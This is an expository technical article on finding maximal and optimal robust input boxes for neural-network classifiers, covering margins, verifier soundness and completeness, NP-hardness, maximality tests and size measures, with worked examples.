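# Maximal robust input regions for neural-network classifiers

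## Input boxes, robustness and verifiers

A neural-network classifier assigns each input, such as an image or a set of sensor readings, to one of a fixed number of classes. Neural-network verification proves statements about such a network for a whole region of inputs at once, while ordinary testing covers only the inputs tried. The most studied property is local robustness, which means that every input in some region around a known input has the same class as that input. The region is usually a box, with a lower and an upper limit for each input feature. A robust box is maximal when no larger robust box contains it. A maximal box shows how far the features can move, separately and together, before the class may change.

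### Classifiers and margins

An input x = (x_1, …, x_d) has d features; a greyscale image of 28 by 28 pixels has d = 784. The classifier maps x to a list of scores f_1(x), f_2(x), …, one for each class, and its answer is the class with the highest score. The network computes these scores in layers. Each unit in a layer multiplies the previous layer's outputs by fixed weights, adds the results and a constant to get z, and applies an activation function to z. A very common activation function is the rectified linear unit, ReLU(z) = max(0, z). A ReLU is active when z is positive, and returns z; otherwise it is inactive and returns 0. Verifying a ReLU network is difficult because its ReLUs can switch between these two cases as the input changes; if we knew which case applied to every ReLU, the scores would be linear functions of the input.

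The decision boundary is the set of inputs at which the top class changes. It can be so close to ordinary inputs that a change too small for a person to notice moves an image across it, which makes the altered image an adversarial example. *Computational Asymmetries in Robust Classification* (Marro and Lombardi, 2023) defines an adversarial example for an input x as an input within a chosen distance ε of x that the classifier puts in a different class.

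How clearly the classifier prefers its answer is a separate matter, and the margin measures it. If c is the class of the given input, the margin at a point x′ is

m(x′) = f_c(x′) − the highest score of any other class at x′.

The margin is positive when class c has the highest score and negative when another class scores higher. It measures a difference in scores, not distance to the decision boundary, so an input with a large margin can still lie very near the boundary if the scores change steeply there.

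### Three families of box

An input box sets a lower bound l_i and an upper bound u_i for each feature. It contains every point x′ with

l_i ≤ x′_i ≤ u_i for i = 1, …, d,

and the given input x is one of these points. The box is robust if the classifier gives every point in it the same class as x. Kabaha and Drachsler-Cohen, in *Maximal Robust Neural Network Specifications via Oracle-guided Numerical Optimization*, restate this condition in terms of the margin: the box is robust if the smallest value of m(x′) inside it is positive. The two versions can differ only where classes tie for the highest score, since the margin there is 0 and the first version depends on how the classifier breaks ties. The second version has a practical advantage. It turns a claim about infinitely many points into a claim about one number, and the number also shows by how much a box passes or fails.

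Boxes differ in how much freedom they leave to whoever chooses the bounds:

| Family | Bounds for feature i | Free parameters | With 784 features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform ball | x_i − ε and x_i + ε | 1 | 1 |
| Symmetric box | x_i − ε_i and x_i + ε_i | d | 784 |
| Asymmetric box | l_i and u_i, chosen separately | 2d | 1,568 |

In *Towards Certifying the Asymmetric Robustness for Neural Networks*, Li, Ji and colleagues derive three kinds of region from one definition, which gives each feature one distance to the left of the input and another to the right. In general, the region is an asymmetric box. If the two distances are equal within each feature, it is a symmetric box, and if they are also equal across all features, it is a uniform ball.

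In their illustration, a single feature runs from 0 to 1. The classifier assigns class 0 to values up to 0.5 and class 1 to values above it, and the given input is 0.3. The input can increase by 0.2 before the class changes. A symmetric region must extend the same 0.2 to the left, so it runs from 0.1 to 0.5. An asymmetric region can extend left to the end of the feature's domain, so it runs from 0 to 0.5.

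With only one feature, a uniform ball and a symmetric box are the same. Suppose there is a second feature, also between 0 and 1, which the classifier ignores, and the given input is (0.3, 0.5). The largest uniform ball has half-width 0.2 in both features and an area of 0.16. The decision boundary limits only the first feature, but the ball must have the same half-width in the second. A symmetric box can keep 0.2 for the first feature and cover the full range of the second, which increases the area to 0.4. An asymmetric box can cover the whole region of class 0, which has an area of 0.5. This is possible only because the decision boundary is parallel to a side of the box. If the boundary were slanted, any box would leave out some of the region.

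### Boxes as a general way to specify inputs

Uniform balls suit images reasonably well because every pixel has the same scale and meaning. The features of other inputs often differ in both, so verification has moved towards general boxes. In *A General Framework for Property-Driven Machine Learning*, Flinkow, Casadio and colleagues (2025) train networks to satisfy logical properties. Their method accepts any input condition that combines constant bounds l_i ≤ x_i ≤ u_i using "and", "or" and "not". A uniform ball around an image, clipped to the valid pixel range, is one special case.

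Another comes from ACAS Xu, an experimental collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft whose networks take five input features. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) lists ten properties that these networks should have. One concerns a distant and much slower intruder, and it applies when the distance is at least 55,947.691 feet, the aircraft's own speed is at least 1,145 feet per second and the intruder's speed is at most 60 feet per second. The two remaining features, both angles, keep their full range. The resulting box describes a type of encounter and is not built around a particular input.

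The safeNLP benchmark, one of the test sets in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026), uses input boxes for language. It starts from a sentence and generates variants with the same meaning. A language model converts each variant into a point with 30 coordinates, and the smallest box around those points becomes the region to verify. A uniform ball around the original sentence could consist mostly of points that don't correspond to real sentences.

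Each bound of a box is a constant, so a box cannot express a condition in which the permitted range of one input depends on another. For example, Flinkow and colleagues worked with a controller for a gliding drone, for which the natural conditions make the permitted y-coordinate depend on the x-coordinate.

In all of these examples, someone chooses the box first and a program then checks it. The search for a maximal box instead starts from a network and an input and has to find the bounds.

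### What a verifier takes in and returns

The program that does the checking is called a verifier. In the annual competition that Ladner and colleagues report on, each task consists of a network, a property and a time limit. *VNN-LIB 2.0* (Roy, Antony and colleagues, 2026) sets out the standard language for writing the property. A simple query lists a lower and an upper limit for each input feature and a condition on the outputs.

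By convention, the query describes a counterexample. For robustness, this is a point in the box at which some other class scores higher than the class of the given input. If the verifier proves that no such point exists, the box is robust. If it finds one, it returns the point, and anyone can run the network on it to confirm the result. A verdict of "robust" is harder for others to check because it comes with no point to test. Ladner and colleagues name a requirement for checkable proofs as a longer-term goal of the competition.

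*Algorithms for Verifying Deep Neural Networks* (Liu, Strong and colleagues, 2020) defines a verifier as sound if a property holds whenever the verifier reports that it holds. A verifier is complete if it never returns "unknown" and its reports of violations are correct. Incomplete verifiers gain speed by replacing the network with a simpler approximation, often a linear one, that covers every output the network can produce and some that it cannot. They may therefore return "unknown" for a robust box. In a search for large boxes, a sound but incomplete verifier only makes the boxes smaller than they could be, whereas an unsound one can certify a box that contains an adversarial example.

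A complete verifier, however, is only guaranteed to reach an answer if it has enough time. One benchmark in the 2026 competition came from a trial of α,β-CROWN, the eventual winner, on six image classifiers trained for provable robustness. With a limit of 1,000 seconds per task, the verifier timed out on 2,994 of 60,000 tasks overall and on 14.33% of the tasks for one network. A search that needs hundreds of verifier calls for one input will run into such timeouts.

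Verifiers also make mistakes in practice. Ladner and colleagues counted wrong answers and missing counterexamples together, and found one for α,β-CROWN, 94 for NeuralSAT and 955 for Agate, an early-stage tool. Some errors are ordinary bugs, and others come from rounding. Roy and colleagues note that verifiers often treat a network as a function on exact real numbers, while the deployed network rounds at every step. The survey *SoK* (2020) listed complete verifiers that rounding made unsound, in ways that an attacker could exploit. The competition's organisers now separate out any counterexample that meets the output condition only within a tolerance of 0.0001. Such a result earns points but cannot overturn another tool's proof. Rounding matters more for maximal boxes than for most uses of a verifier, because the sides of a maximal box extend to the decision boundary, where the margin is close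 to 0 and rounding can change the predicted class.

### Why exact verification is hard

Checking the corners of a box is enough for a linear classifier, but a ReLU network can have its smallest margin anywhere in the box. Katz and colleagues argued that deciding whether a counterexample exists for such a network is NP-complete. NP is the class of yes-or-no problems in which every "yes" has a short certificate that a computer can check quickly, and the NP-complete problems are the hardest of them. Nobody knows an algorithm that solves every case of an NP-complete problem quickly.

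*Reachability In Simple Neural Networks* (Sälzer and Lange, 2022) repaired gaps in the original proof. To show that the problem lies in NP, Katz and colleagues had used the counterexample itself as the certificate, without showing that one exists with a manageable number of digits. Sälzer and Lange instead used an activation pattern, which records whether each ReLU is active or inactive. The network is linear once the pattern is fixed, so linear programming can decide in polynomial time whether the box contains a counterexample with that pattern. An ACAS Xu network has 300 ReLUs and so 2^300 conceivable patterns (roughly 2 × 10^90), too many to check one by one. Complete verifiers are usable because they can rule out most patterns in large groups.

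The other half of the proof shows that a fast verifier would also solve a standard logic puzzle, 3SAT. The puzzle gives a list of clauses such as "a or b or not c" and asks for an assignment of true and false that satisfies them all. Write 1 for true and 0 for false. Then "not c" becomes 1 − c, and "a or b or c" becomes

1 − ReLU(1 − a − b − c),

which equals 1 if at least one of the three is true and 0 if none is. A final unit adds up the n clauses. Let every variable range over the box from 0 to 1, and ask whether the sum can reach n.

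This first attempt fails because variables can take fractional values. With every variable at 0.5, every clause comes out as 1, whether or not the puzzle has a solution. Katz and colleagues tried to exclude fractions by computing ReLU(ε − x) + ReLU(x − 1 + ε) for each variable x, with a small ε, and requiring a result between 0 and ε. But x = 0.5 gives 0, which is within that range. Requiring the result to equal ε exactly leaves only x = 0 and x = 1, which makes the reduction correct. The competition's SAT ReLU benchmark uses a related construction to encode 50 solvable and 50 unsolvable formulas as networks, so that the organisers know the right answers beforehand.

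Marro and Lombardi proved that the special case of robustness is no easier, since deciding whether a uniform ball contains an adversarial example is NP-complete for ReLU classifiers. Proving that it contains none is therefore coNP-complete, where coNP is the class of problems whose "no" answers have short certificates. Wurm (2026), in *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems*, places the verification of interval properties of ReLU networks in the same class. Sälzer and Lange showed that a single hidden layer and a single output are enough for hardness. These results all concern the worst case, so verifiers may still do well on many networks of practical interest.

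### The largest uniform ball

Each call to a complete verifier may take a lot of computation, but finding the largest uniform ball takes few calls. If the ball with half-width ε is robust, so is every smaller one, because it lies inside. A single threshold therefore separates the robust balls from the rest, and binary search finds it. The search in *Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement* (2026) keeps two half-widths, a smaller one that the verifier has proved robust and a larger one that it has not. It tests the midpoint, which then replaces one of the two. Ten tests reduce a gap of 0.01 to about 0.00001. The search returns the smaller half-width, so the verifier has proved the final ball robust.

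In the example with the input 0.3, a search between 0 and 0.3 first tries 0.15, which is safe. It then tries 0.225, which is unsafe, and 0.1875, which is safe, and closes in on 0.2. *Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts* (2026) describes repeated verifier calls of this kind as a standard way to measure robustness around an input. The search can get as close to the true threshold as the user likes if the verifier is complete, but an incomplete verifier yields only an underestimate. *Input Validation for Neural Networks via Runtime Local Robustness Verification* (2020) marks this distinction with the terms "exact" and "approximate" robustness radius.

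Asymmetric boxes have no equivalent of the binary search used for uniform balls. Kabaha and Drachsler-Cohen describe the task as a search through a space of 2d dimensions, whereas a uniform ball needs only a search along a line. Uniform balls around the same input always nest, so one answer from the verifier rules out half of the remaining range. Asymmetric boxes may not nest. If one box reaches further in the first feature and another reaches further in the second, proving one box robust doesn't settle whether the other is.

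## When a robust box is maximal

Since asymmetric boxes need not nest, a search among them needs its own way to recognise a box that it cannot improve. Kabaha and Drachsler-Cohen start from a correctly classified input and look for a box that meets three conditions:

1. The box is robust.
2. Every box that expands it is not robust.
3. It has the largest norm, a measure of size, among the boxes that meet conditions 1 and 2.

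Expanding a box means moving at least one bound outward and none inward. A box is maximal if it meets conditions 1 and 2, and optimal if it also meets condition 3.

A small example illustrates condition 2. Suppose there are two features, each between −1 and 1, and the given input is (0, 0). The classifier gives a point the same class as the input if x_1 + x_2 ≤ 1, and a different class otherwise. The decision boundary is the line x_1 + x_2 = 1, which cuts off the top right corner of the domain. Within any box, x_1 + x_2 is largest at the top right corner, so a box is robust exactly when its upper bounds satisfy u_1 + u_2 ≤ 1, whatever its lower bounds are.

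The largest uniform ball runs from −0.5 to 0.5 in both features. It touches the decision boundary at (0.5, 0.5), so no larger uniform ball is robust. The ball is not maximal, because both lower bounds can move to −1 without including any point of the other class. This gives the box [−1, 0.5] × [−1, 0.5], which has an area of 2.25, compared with 1 for the ball. This box is maximal, because raising either upper bound would make u_1 + u_2 exceed 1.

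Papers often call the largest robust uniform ball "maximal", but only in the sense that no larger uniform ball is robust. In this example, a symmetric box isn't maximal even if its widths differ between features. It is robust when its half-widths a and b satisfy a + b ≤ 1, so they cannot both be 1. At least one lower bound therefore lies above −1 and can be lowered without losing robustness.

The maximal boxes in this example are

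[−1, u_1] × [−1, u_2], with u_1 + u_2 = 1 and both upper bounds between 0 and 1.

The upper bounds cannot be negative because the box must contain the input. Every value of u_1 from 0 to 1 gives a different maximal box, so there are infinitely many. None of them contains another, because a maximal box that is wider in one feature is narrower by the same amount in the other. Which one is largest depends on how we measure size.

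### Testing one bound at a time

Condition 2 refers to infinitely many larger boxes, but it can be tested because every box inside a robust box is also robust. Each point of the inner box is also in the outer box, so it has the class of the given input. For the same reason, the smallest margin over the inner box is at least as large as the smallest margin over the outer box.

Suppose a robust box B is not maximal. Then some larger robust box B′ contains it, and at least one bound of B′ lies further out than the same bound of B. Moving only that bound of B to its position in B′ gives a box that is larger than B and lies inside B′, so it is robust. A robust box is therefore maximal exactly when none of its 2d bounds can move outward alone.

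The check for each bound can leave out the box itself, which the verifier has already proved robust. If the upper bound of feature i moves out by t, the new points form a thin slab:

u_i < x′_i ≤ u_i + t, and l_j ≤ x′_j ≤ u_j for every other feature j.

There are 2d such slabs, one for each bound, which makes four in the example and 1,568 for an image of 28 by 28 pixels. If a bound cannot move outward at all, its slab contains an adversarial example however small t is. For the box [−1, 0.5] × [−1, 0.5] and t = 0.1, the right slab contains (0.6, 0.5) and the top slab contains (0.5, 0.6). The coordinates of each point sum to 1.1, so neither upper bound can move by 0.1. For the uniform ball, the left slab has no point whose coordinates sum to more than 0, so that bound can move.

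Showing that a box is maximal thus requires a proof that it is robust and, for each bound, an adversarial example that lies beyond that bound only. For the smaller box [−1, 0] × [−1, 0], the adversarial example (0.6, 0.6) lies beyond both upper bounds. Neither bound is stuck, because either can move to 1 while the other stays at 0, but they cannot both move to 1 because the box would then contain (0.6, 0.6). A bound that is not stuck can therefore become stuck when another bound moves.

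The slab also lets the other features vary over their whole range in the box, so the test is stricter than changing one feature of the original input. *Interpretable Regional Descriptors* (Dandl, Casalicchio and colleagues, 2023) also defines maximality by moving one bound at a time, and it illustrates boxes with a credit-risk model. A customer aged 22 asks for a loan of €4,000, and the model predicts a moderate risk. If only her age changes, the prediction stays the same from 19 to 75, the full range in the data. In the box, where the other features vary too, her age can only run from 19 to 22. The range of the loan amount also shrinks, from €2,127–€8,424 when it varies alone to €4,000–€5,389 in the box.

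If a classifier ignores a feature, extending the box along that feature only repeats scores that already occur inside the box, so the box stays robust. A maximal box must therefore cover the full range of every ignored feature, as Dandl and colleagues prove.

The one-bound test works only because a robust box allows no exceptions. Some explanation methods do allow them. Anchors, for example, by default accepts a box in which 95% of the points keep their class. In *On Computing Probabilistic Abductive Explanations*, Izza, Huang and colleagues (2022) studied a closely related problem, in which some features are fixed at their given values and the others vary freely. They look for a set of fixed features that has no smaller subset that would do. Testing the removal of one feature at a time is enough if every point has to keep its class. But if only a certain share of points has to, a set can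 pass all of these tests even though a smaller subset would do. Such cases were rare in their experiments.

The same can happen with boxes. Suppose two features run from 0 to 10, and a point has the class of the given input (0.5, 0.5) if both features are at most 1 or both are above 1. Let a box be acceptable if at least 80% of its area has that class. The box [0, 1.25] × [0, 1] reaches exactly 80%. Moving either upper bound outward lowers the share, so no single move leads to a larger acceptable box. Yet the whole domain is acceptable, at 82%.

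### Bounds at the edge of the domain

In the first example, the lower bounds of every maximal box are −1, the lowest valid input value. The slab outside such a bound contains no valid inputs, so the bound can be maximal without an adversarial example there. Condition 2 should therefore consider only larger boxes that lie within the domain. Kabaha and Drachsler-Cohen explicitly exempt any bound that has reached the lowest or highest possible value of its feature from their guarantee of maximality.

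Without limits on the features, the lower bounds in the example could decrease indefinitely, and no finite box would be maximal. Kabaha and Drachsler-Cohen avoid this by assuming that every feature has a minimum and a maximum. *Delivering Inflated Explanations* (Izza, Ignatiev and colleagues, 2023) also allows features without limits, and extends a feature's range to infinity if no value on that side changes the class.

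A maximal box often has some bounds stopped by adversarial examples and others at the edge of the domain. For a small network, again with both features between −1 and 1, Kabaha and Drachsler-Cohen computed the maximal box [0.065, 0.878] × [0.649, 1] around the input (0.075, 0.93). The upper bound of the second feature is at the edge of the domain, and adversarial examples stop the other three bounds. In an image with a black background, the lower bounds of all the background pixels are at the edge from the start, so a test of maximality needs fewer than 2d slabs.

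For a linear classifier with two classes, at least half of the 2d bounds of any maximal box are at the edge of the domain. Each feature has at most one direction of change that brings the input closer to the decision boundary. Changing the feature in the other direction is always safe, so a maximal box extends to the edge of the domain on that side. A uniform ball limits that bound to the same distance as all the others. The decision boundary of a ReLU network can bend around the input, so adversarial examples may limit both bounds of a feature.

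### Why strict positivity rules out a maximal box

So far, points on the decision boundary have counted as members of the given input's class. Kabaha and Drachsler-Cohen's margin condition excludes them, since it requires the smallest margin in a box to be greater than 0. If the margin in the example is 1 − x_1 − x_2, a box satisfies this condition only if u_1 + u_2 is less than 1, so no box is maximal.

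The box [−1, 0.5] × [−1, 0.49] has a smallest margin of 0.01. Raising the second upper bound to 0.495 leaves a margin of 0.005, so the larger box passes too. Raising it again to 0.4975 leaves 0.0025, and we can keep halving the margin forever without reaching zero. There is therefore no maximal box, for the same reason that there is no largest number below 1.

The argument applies to every ReLU network. Its margin is a continuous function made of finitely many linear pieces, so there is a number L > 0 such that the margin changes by at most L × s if no feature changes by more than s. If the smallest margin m_0 in a box is positive, every bound can move outward by m_0 / (2L), or to the edge of the domain if that is closer, and the margin stays positive throughout the new box. This is because each point of the new box is within m_0 / (2L) of some point of the old box in every feature, so its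 margin is at least m_0 / 2.

The new box is therefore robust, and it is larger than the old one unless the old one already filled the domain. Under the strict condition, only the whole domain can be maximal, so no maximal box exists if any input belongs to another class. This is because the set of points with a positive margin is open, meaning that each point has some room around it within the set. A robust box that includes its own sides can therefore always be enlarged unless it fills the domain.

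Stating robustness in terms of classes instead of margins doesn't remove the difficulty, because the result then depends on how the classifier breaks ties. *Generalizing Logic-based Explanations for Machine Learning Classifiers via Optimization* (Rocha Filho, Rocha Neto and Rocha, 2026) partly uses linear support vector machines, which compute a single score. A score of 0 or more means class +1, and a negative score means class −1. An input in class +1 can have maximal boxes that touch the decision boundary. An input in class −1 has no maximal box unless the whole domain is in that class. This difference comes entirely from the convention that a score of 0 counts as class +1.

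### Three repairs

**Allowing ties.** The simplest repair is to accept a smallest margin of exactly 0, as the first example did. Maximal boxes then always exist, and every robust box lies inside one. The bounds have limited ranges, and if a sequence of boxes with no negative margin converges, its limit has no negative margin either. So among the acceptable boxes that contain a given robust box, one has the greatest total width, summed over the features. No other acceptable box can contain this one and be larger, because its total width would be greater.

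Dandl and colleagues use this repair in their two-class experiments, where they accept every predicted probability from 0.5 to 1, including the tie at 0.5. Allowing ties weakens the guarantee slightly, because the classifier may assign a tied point to another class. The tied points usually form only a thin boundary. But if a network applies a ReLU to its final scores, all the scores can be 0 throughout a region, and a box that allows ties could include the entire region.

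**Using a step tolerance.** Another option keeps the strict condition but requires only that no bound can move outward by a chosen step t. The test is then finite because it checks one slab of thickness t for each bound. By the sub-box argument, if a robust box containing this one extended t or more beyond it on any side, the bound on that side alone could have moved by t. Any larger robust box containing this one therefore gains less than t on each side, and its average diameter is greater by less than 2t.

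Searches for uniform balls already work this way. The search in *Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts*, for example, stops at a chosen precision or when it reaches its time limit. For boxes, Rocha Filho and colleagues use an optimiser to find the nearest value of a feature at which the class can change, counting a tie between a neural network's scores as a change. They then place the bound a small distance ε inside that value. If no value on that side changes the class, they set the bound at the limit of the domain.

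A grading example in *Delivering Inflated Explanations*, by Izza and colleagues, shows the effect of a coarse step. A student's final score is the larger of the optional project mark and the weighted sum 0.3 × quiz + 0.6 × exam + 0.1 × homework. All marks run from 0 to 10. A score of at least 7 but below 9 earns a B, and 9 or more earns an A. The student has 5 for the quiz, 10 for the exam, 5 for the homework and 8 for the project, which gives a B.

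With a step of 0.2, the method finds that the grade stays the same for any quiz mark from 0 to 6.6 and any project mark from 7 to 8.8, whatever the exam and homework marks are. The upper limits could be anything below about 6.67 for the quiz and 9 for the project, but neither mark has a largest safe value, because a score of exactly 9 is already an A. The lower limit of 7 is exact, because a score of exactly 7 is still a B.

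Some features can take only certain values. An 8-bit pixel, for example, can take only whole-number values from 0 to 255, so there are finitely many boxes around an image, and at least one of the robust ones must be maximal. Moving a bound to the next pixel value is enough to test it. No tolerance is needed, and ties cause no difficulty. If the features in the first example can only be multiples of 0.5 and ties count as a change of class, there are exactly two maximal boxes, [−1, 0.5] × [−1, 0] and [−1, 0] × [−1, 0.5].

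Most verifiers, however, treat pixels as real numbers. Such a verifier may find a counterexample that needs a pixel value of 100.4, which no image in this format can have, and the bound then appears impossible to extend when it can be extended. To avoid this, the encoding has to restrict inputs to whole pixel values. Models built from decision trees don't have this problem because they only compare each feature with a finite list of thresholds. As Izza and colleagues point out, if the other features are fixed, a tree gives the same output for every value in an interval between neighbouring thresholds, so these intervals form an exact grid even for a continuous feature.

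A sample of data cannot replace a complete grid for checking whether a box is maximal. Dandl and colleagues tested boxes from MaxBox, a method that looks for the largest box containing no sampled points with an unacceptable prediction. When the method used training data, 60% of its boxes were maximal judged by those data, but only 6% were maximal judged by newly sampled points.

### Why a robust box may not be maximal

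A robust box can fail to be maximal for three reasons. One is that its shape may be too restricted, as with the uniform ball in the first example. Even a perfect verifier with unlimited time could not enlarge that ball, because every larger uniform ball contains an adversarial example. The box can grow only if its bounds can move separately.

The verifier may also fail to prove that a larger box is robust even when it is. An incomplete verifier may be unable to find a proof. A complete verifier works by splitting the problem into easier and easier parts, according to *Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks* (2025), and may run out of time before it finishes. In both cases the search has to leave the bound where it is, but it has not shown that the bound cannot be moved outward.

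Finally, the search may stop while the verifier could still prove a larger box robust. Kabaha and Drachsler-Cohen account for these possibilities in the conditions of their guarantee. Their boxes are asymmetric, so the shape is not restricted. The guarantee also assumes a precise verifier, small steps and a search that ends only when every bound has reached an obstacle or the edge of the domain.

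## Measuring size and finding the optimal box

A search that meets these conditions ends at one of the input's maximal boxes, but not necessarily the largest. To compare maximal boxes, we need a measure of size.

### Five measures and three rankings

Write w_i = u_i − l_i for the width of a box in feature i. Five measures are in use:

| Measure | Formula |
|---|---|
| Total width (L1 norm) | w_1 + w_2 + … + w_d |
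| Average diameter | (w_1 + w_2 + … + w_d) / d |
| L2 norm | √(w_1² + w_2² + … + w_d²) |
| Volume | w_1 × w_2 × … × w_d |
| Geometric mean of the widths | (w_1 × w_2 × … × w_d)^(1/d) |

The average diameter is the total width divided by d, so these two measures always rank boxes in the same order. The volume and the geometric mean share a second ranking, and the L2 norm, which is the length of the box's diagonal, gives a third. Kabaha and Drachsler-Cohen define the optimal box for any norm in this family, but their program supports only the L1 norm. Liu, Tomioka and Cevher (2019), in *On Certifying Non-uniform Bounds against Adversarial Attacks*, maximise the volume, as do Li and colleagues.

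The total width and the L2 norm depend on the units of the features. If one feature is an age in years and another an income in euros, the income will dominate the sum. *Understanding Fixed Predictions via Confined Regions* (Lawless, Weng and colleagues, 2025) avoids this by dividing each width by the full range of its feature before adding. Rankings by volume don't depend on the units, because changing a unit multiplies the volume of every box by the same factor.

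Papers also define width differently. Liu and colleagues work with symmetric boxes and report the geometric mean of the half-widths, the distances from the input to the sides. Li and colleagues add the distances on the left and right to get full widths, which Kabaha and Drachsler-Cohen also use. A uniform ball with half-width 0.03 is reported as 0.03 in the first paper and 0.06 in the other two. Ratios between boxes from the same paper are unaffected, but comparing figures across the papers requires doubling those from Liu and colleagues.

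Even after doubling, an average diameter can differ from a geometric mean. If half of an image's 784 pixels have a width of 1 and the other half a width of 0.01, the average diameter is 0.505 but the geometric mean is 0.1. This box has the same volume as a uniform ball of width 0.1, but about five times its average diameter. The geometric mean never exceeds the average diameter, and the two are equal only if all the widths are equal. A box with more volume than a uniform ball therefore also has a larger average diameter, but a box with a larger average diameter may not have more volume.

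### How the measure decides which box is optimal

In the earlier example with the decision boundary x_1 + x_2 = 1, the measures compare the uniform ball and two of the maximal boxes as follows:

| Box | Widths | Total width | Average diameter | L2 norm | Volume |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform ball | 1 and 1 | 2 | 1.0 | √2 ≈ 1.41 | 1 |
| [−1, 0.5] × [−1, 0.5] | 1.5 and 1.5 | 3 | 1.5 | √4.5 ≈ 2.12 | 2.25 |
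| [−1, 1] × [−1, 0] | 2 and 1 | 3 | 1.5 | √5 ≈ 2.24 | 2 |

Every maximal box in this example has widths 1.5 + t and 1.5 − t for some t between −0.5 and 0.5. The total width is always 3, so every maximal box is optimal by that measure. The volume is 2.25 − t², which is largest for the square at t = 0. The squared L2 norm of the widths is 4.5 + 2t², which is largest at t = ±0.5 and smallest for the same square that has the most volume.

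Measures of a box's size differ in how much they increase when one feature's range widens slightly. The total width increases by the same amount whichever feature it is. Widening the narrowest feature increases the volume most, while widening the widest increases the L2 norm most. A search that maximises volume will therefore tend to spread width evenly across the features, whereas one that maximises the L2 norm will concentrate it.

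For a linear classifier with two classes, we can work out the optimal symmetric box by hand. Let m be the margin at the input, and let a_i be the amount by which the margin falls when feature i moves one unit towards the decision boundary. A symmetric box with half-widths ε_i is robust if

a_1 ε_1 + a_2 ε_2 + … + a_d ε_d ≤ m.

Each unit of width in feature i uses up a_i of the margin m. If no bound reaches the edge of the domain, the volume is largest when every feature uses an equal share of the margin, which gives ε_i = m / (d × a_i). Liu and colleagues point out that with a linear boundary the input affects only m, so a different input changes the scale of this box but not its proportions. Maximising the total width instead uses the margin on the feature with the smallest a_i, and moves to the next feature only when the first has reached the edge of its domain. The resulting box may not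 let the most sensitive features move at all.

### When an optimal box is also maximal

Kabaha and Drachsler-Cohen define the optimal box as the largest of the maximal robust boxes. For most measures, it would be enough to look for the largest robust box. If the measure grows with every expansion, this box must be maximal, because any larger robust box containing it would have a greater size.

The total width and the L2 norm grow whenever any bound moves outward. The volume also grows, unless another feature has zero width, in which case the volume stays at zero. This is not a problem if the margin at the input is positive. The input then has some room around it in every feature, so some robust box has positive volume, and the box with the largest volume cannot have a zero width.

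The argument fails for a measure that some expansions leave unchanged, such as the largest single width. In the example, the box [−1, 1] × [0, 0] is robust and has a width of 2 in the first feature. No box in the domain can be wider, so this box is optimal by this measure. It isn't maximal, because the lower bound of the second feature can still move from 0 to −1. The larger box also has a largest width of 2, so the measure ranks the two boxes equally.

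Zero widths can also cause problems for a search that follows the slope of the measure. Kabaha and Drachsler-Cohen start their search from a box that contains only the input, so every width is zero. They leave the square root out of the L2 norm, which doesn't affect the ranking of boxes, but the slope of w_i² is 2w_i, which is zero at the start. They note that standard corrections exist. For the L1 norm, their program sets the slope to 1 for the upper bound and −1 for the lower bound.

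### How far a maximal box can be from the optimum

A maximal box may be much smaller than the optimal one. Change the rule of the example so that a point has the class of the input (0, 0) if 10x_1 + x_2 ≤ 1. The first feature now uses up the margin ten times as fast as the second. Both lower bounds of a maximal box are again at −1, and the upper bounds satisfy 10u_1 + u_2 = 1. Two of the maximal boxes are

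- [−1, 0.1] × [−1, 0], with a total width of 2.1 and a volume of 1.1;
- [−1, 0] × [−1, 1], with a total width of 3 and a volume of 2.

The second box is optimal by total width, L2 norm and volume. The first box uses the whole margin to extend the sensitive feature by only 0.1, which prevents extending the other feature by 1. A search that extended the sensitive feature first would end with the first box.

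In this example, the input lies in the middle of the domain, and the two safe directions contribute a width of 1 each to every maximal box. Without them, the gap can be much wider. Suppose that 784 features run from 0 to 1, that the input is 0 in all of them, and that its class covers the points with

783x_1 + x_2 + x_3 + … + x_784 ≤ 783.

One maximal box lets the first feature take its full range and fixes the other 783 at 0, for a total width of 1. Another fixes the first feature at 0 and lets the others take their full range, for a total width of 783. Both are maximal because no bound of either box can move outward alone.

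The difference may be small in practice. For the small two-feature network of the previous section, Kabaha and Drachsler-Cohen's maximal box has widths of 0.813 and 0.351, for an average diameter of 0.582. The optimal box around the same input has an average diameter about 7% larger. A search that only expands its box cannot get from the first box to the second, because some bound of the first has to move inward before another can move outward.

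### Small ratios over many features

Volume ratios between boxes with many features can be enormous even when the widths differ little. With 784 features, increasing every width by 1% multiplies the volume by about 2,400. Li and colleagues compared boxes for a classifier of greyscale clothing images with 784 pixels. The geometric mean of the widths was 1.41 times as large for their asymmetric boxes as for uniform balls, and 1.33 times as large as for symmetric boxes. They express this as volume ratios of 1.41^784 (about 10^117) and 1.33^784 (about 10^97).

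These powers describe a typical image at best, because the geometric means are averages over 2,000 images. They also don't show which features got wider intervals. If a tenth of the pixels had intervals 31 times as wide and the rest were unchanged, the geometric mean would also be 1.41 times as large.

The boxes also remain a tiny part of the domain. If pixel values run from −1 to 1, a uniform ball with half-width 0.03 covers 3% of each pixel's range. Across 784 pixels, its share of the domain's volume is 0.03^784, or about 10^−1194. A box with 10^117 times the volume still covers only about 10^−1077 of the domain. The geometric mean is easier to interpret because it stays on the scale of a single feature.

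Such small numbers also cause problems for the search. Standard floating-point arithmetic cannot represent positive numbers much below 10^−324, so a computer would round the product of the half-widths to 0. Liu and colleagues instead maximise the sum of the half-widths' logarithms, which has its maximum at the same box. They chose this sum for numerical stability and because its negative, which their program minimises, is a convex function.

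### Finding the optimum

Proving that a box is optimal is harder than proving that it is maximal. A proof of maximality takes one proof of robustness and at most 2d adversarial examples, all close to the box's sides. To prove that the box is optimal, we have to rule out every larger box that contains the input, including boxes with quite different proportions. Li and colleagues call their version of the problem "at least NP-complete", because certifying symmetric boxes is already that hard.

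With two features, exhaustive search is possible. Kabaha and Drachsler-Cohen use a grid to locate all the decision boundaries around an input, derive all the maximal boxes from them and keep the one with the largest L1 norm. They use the result only as a benchmark for faster methods and describe the approach as highly impractical. A grid with 100 values per feature has 10,000 points for two features and 10^1568 for 784. The accuracy of the optimum depends on the grid spacing, because a strip of another class can pass between neighbouring grid points.

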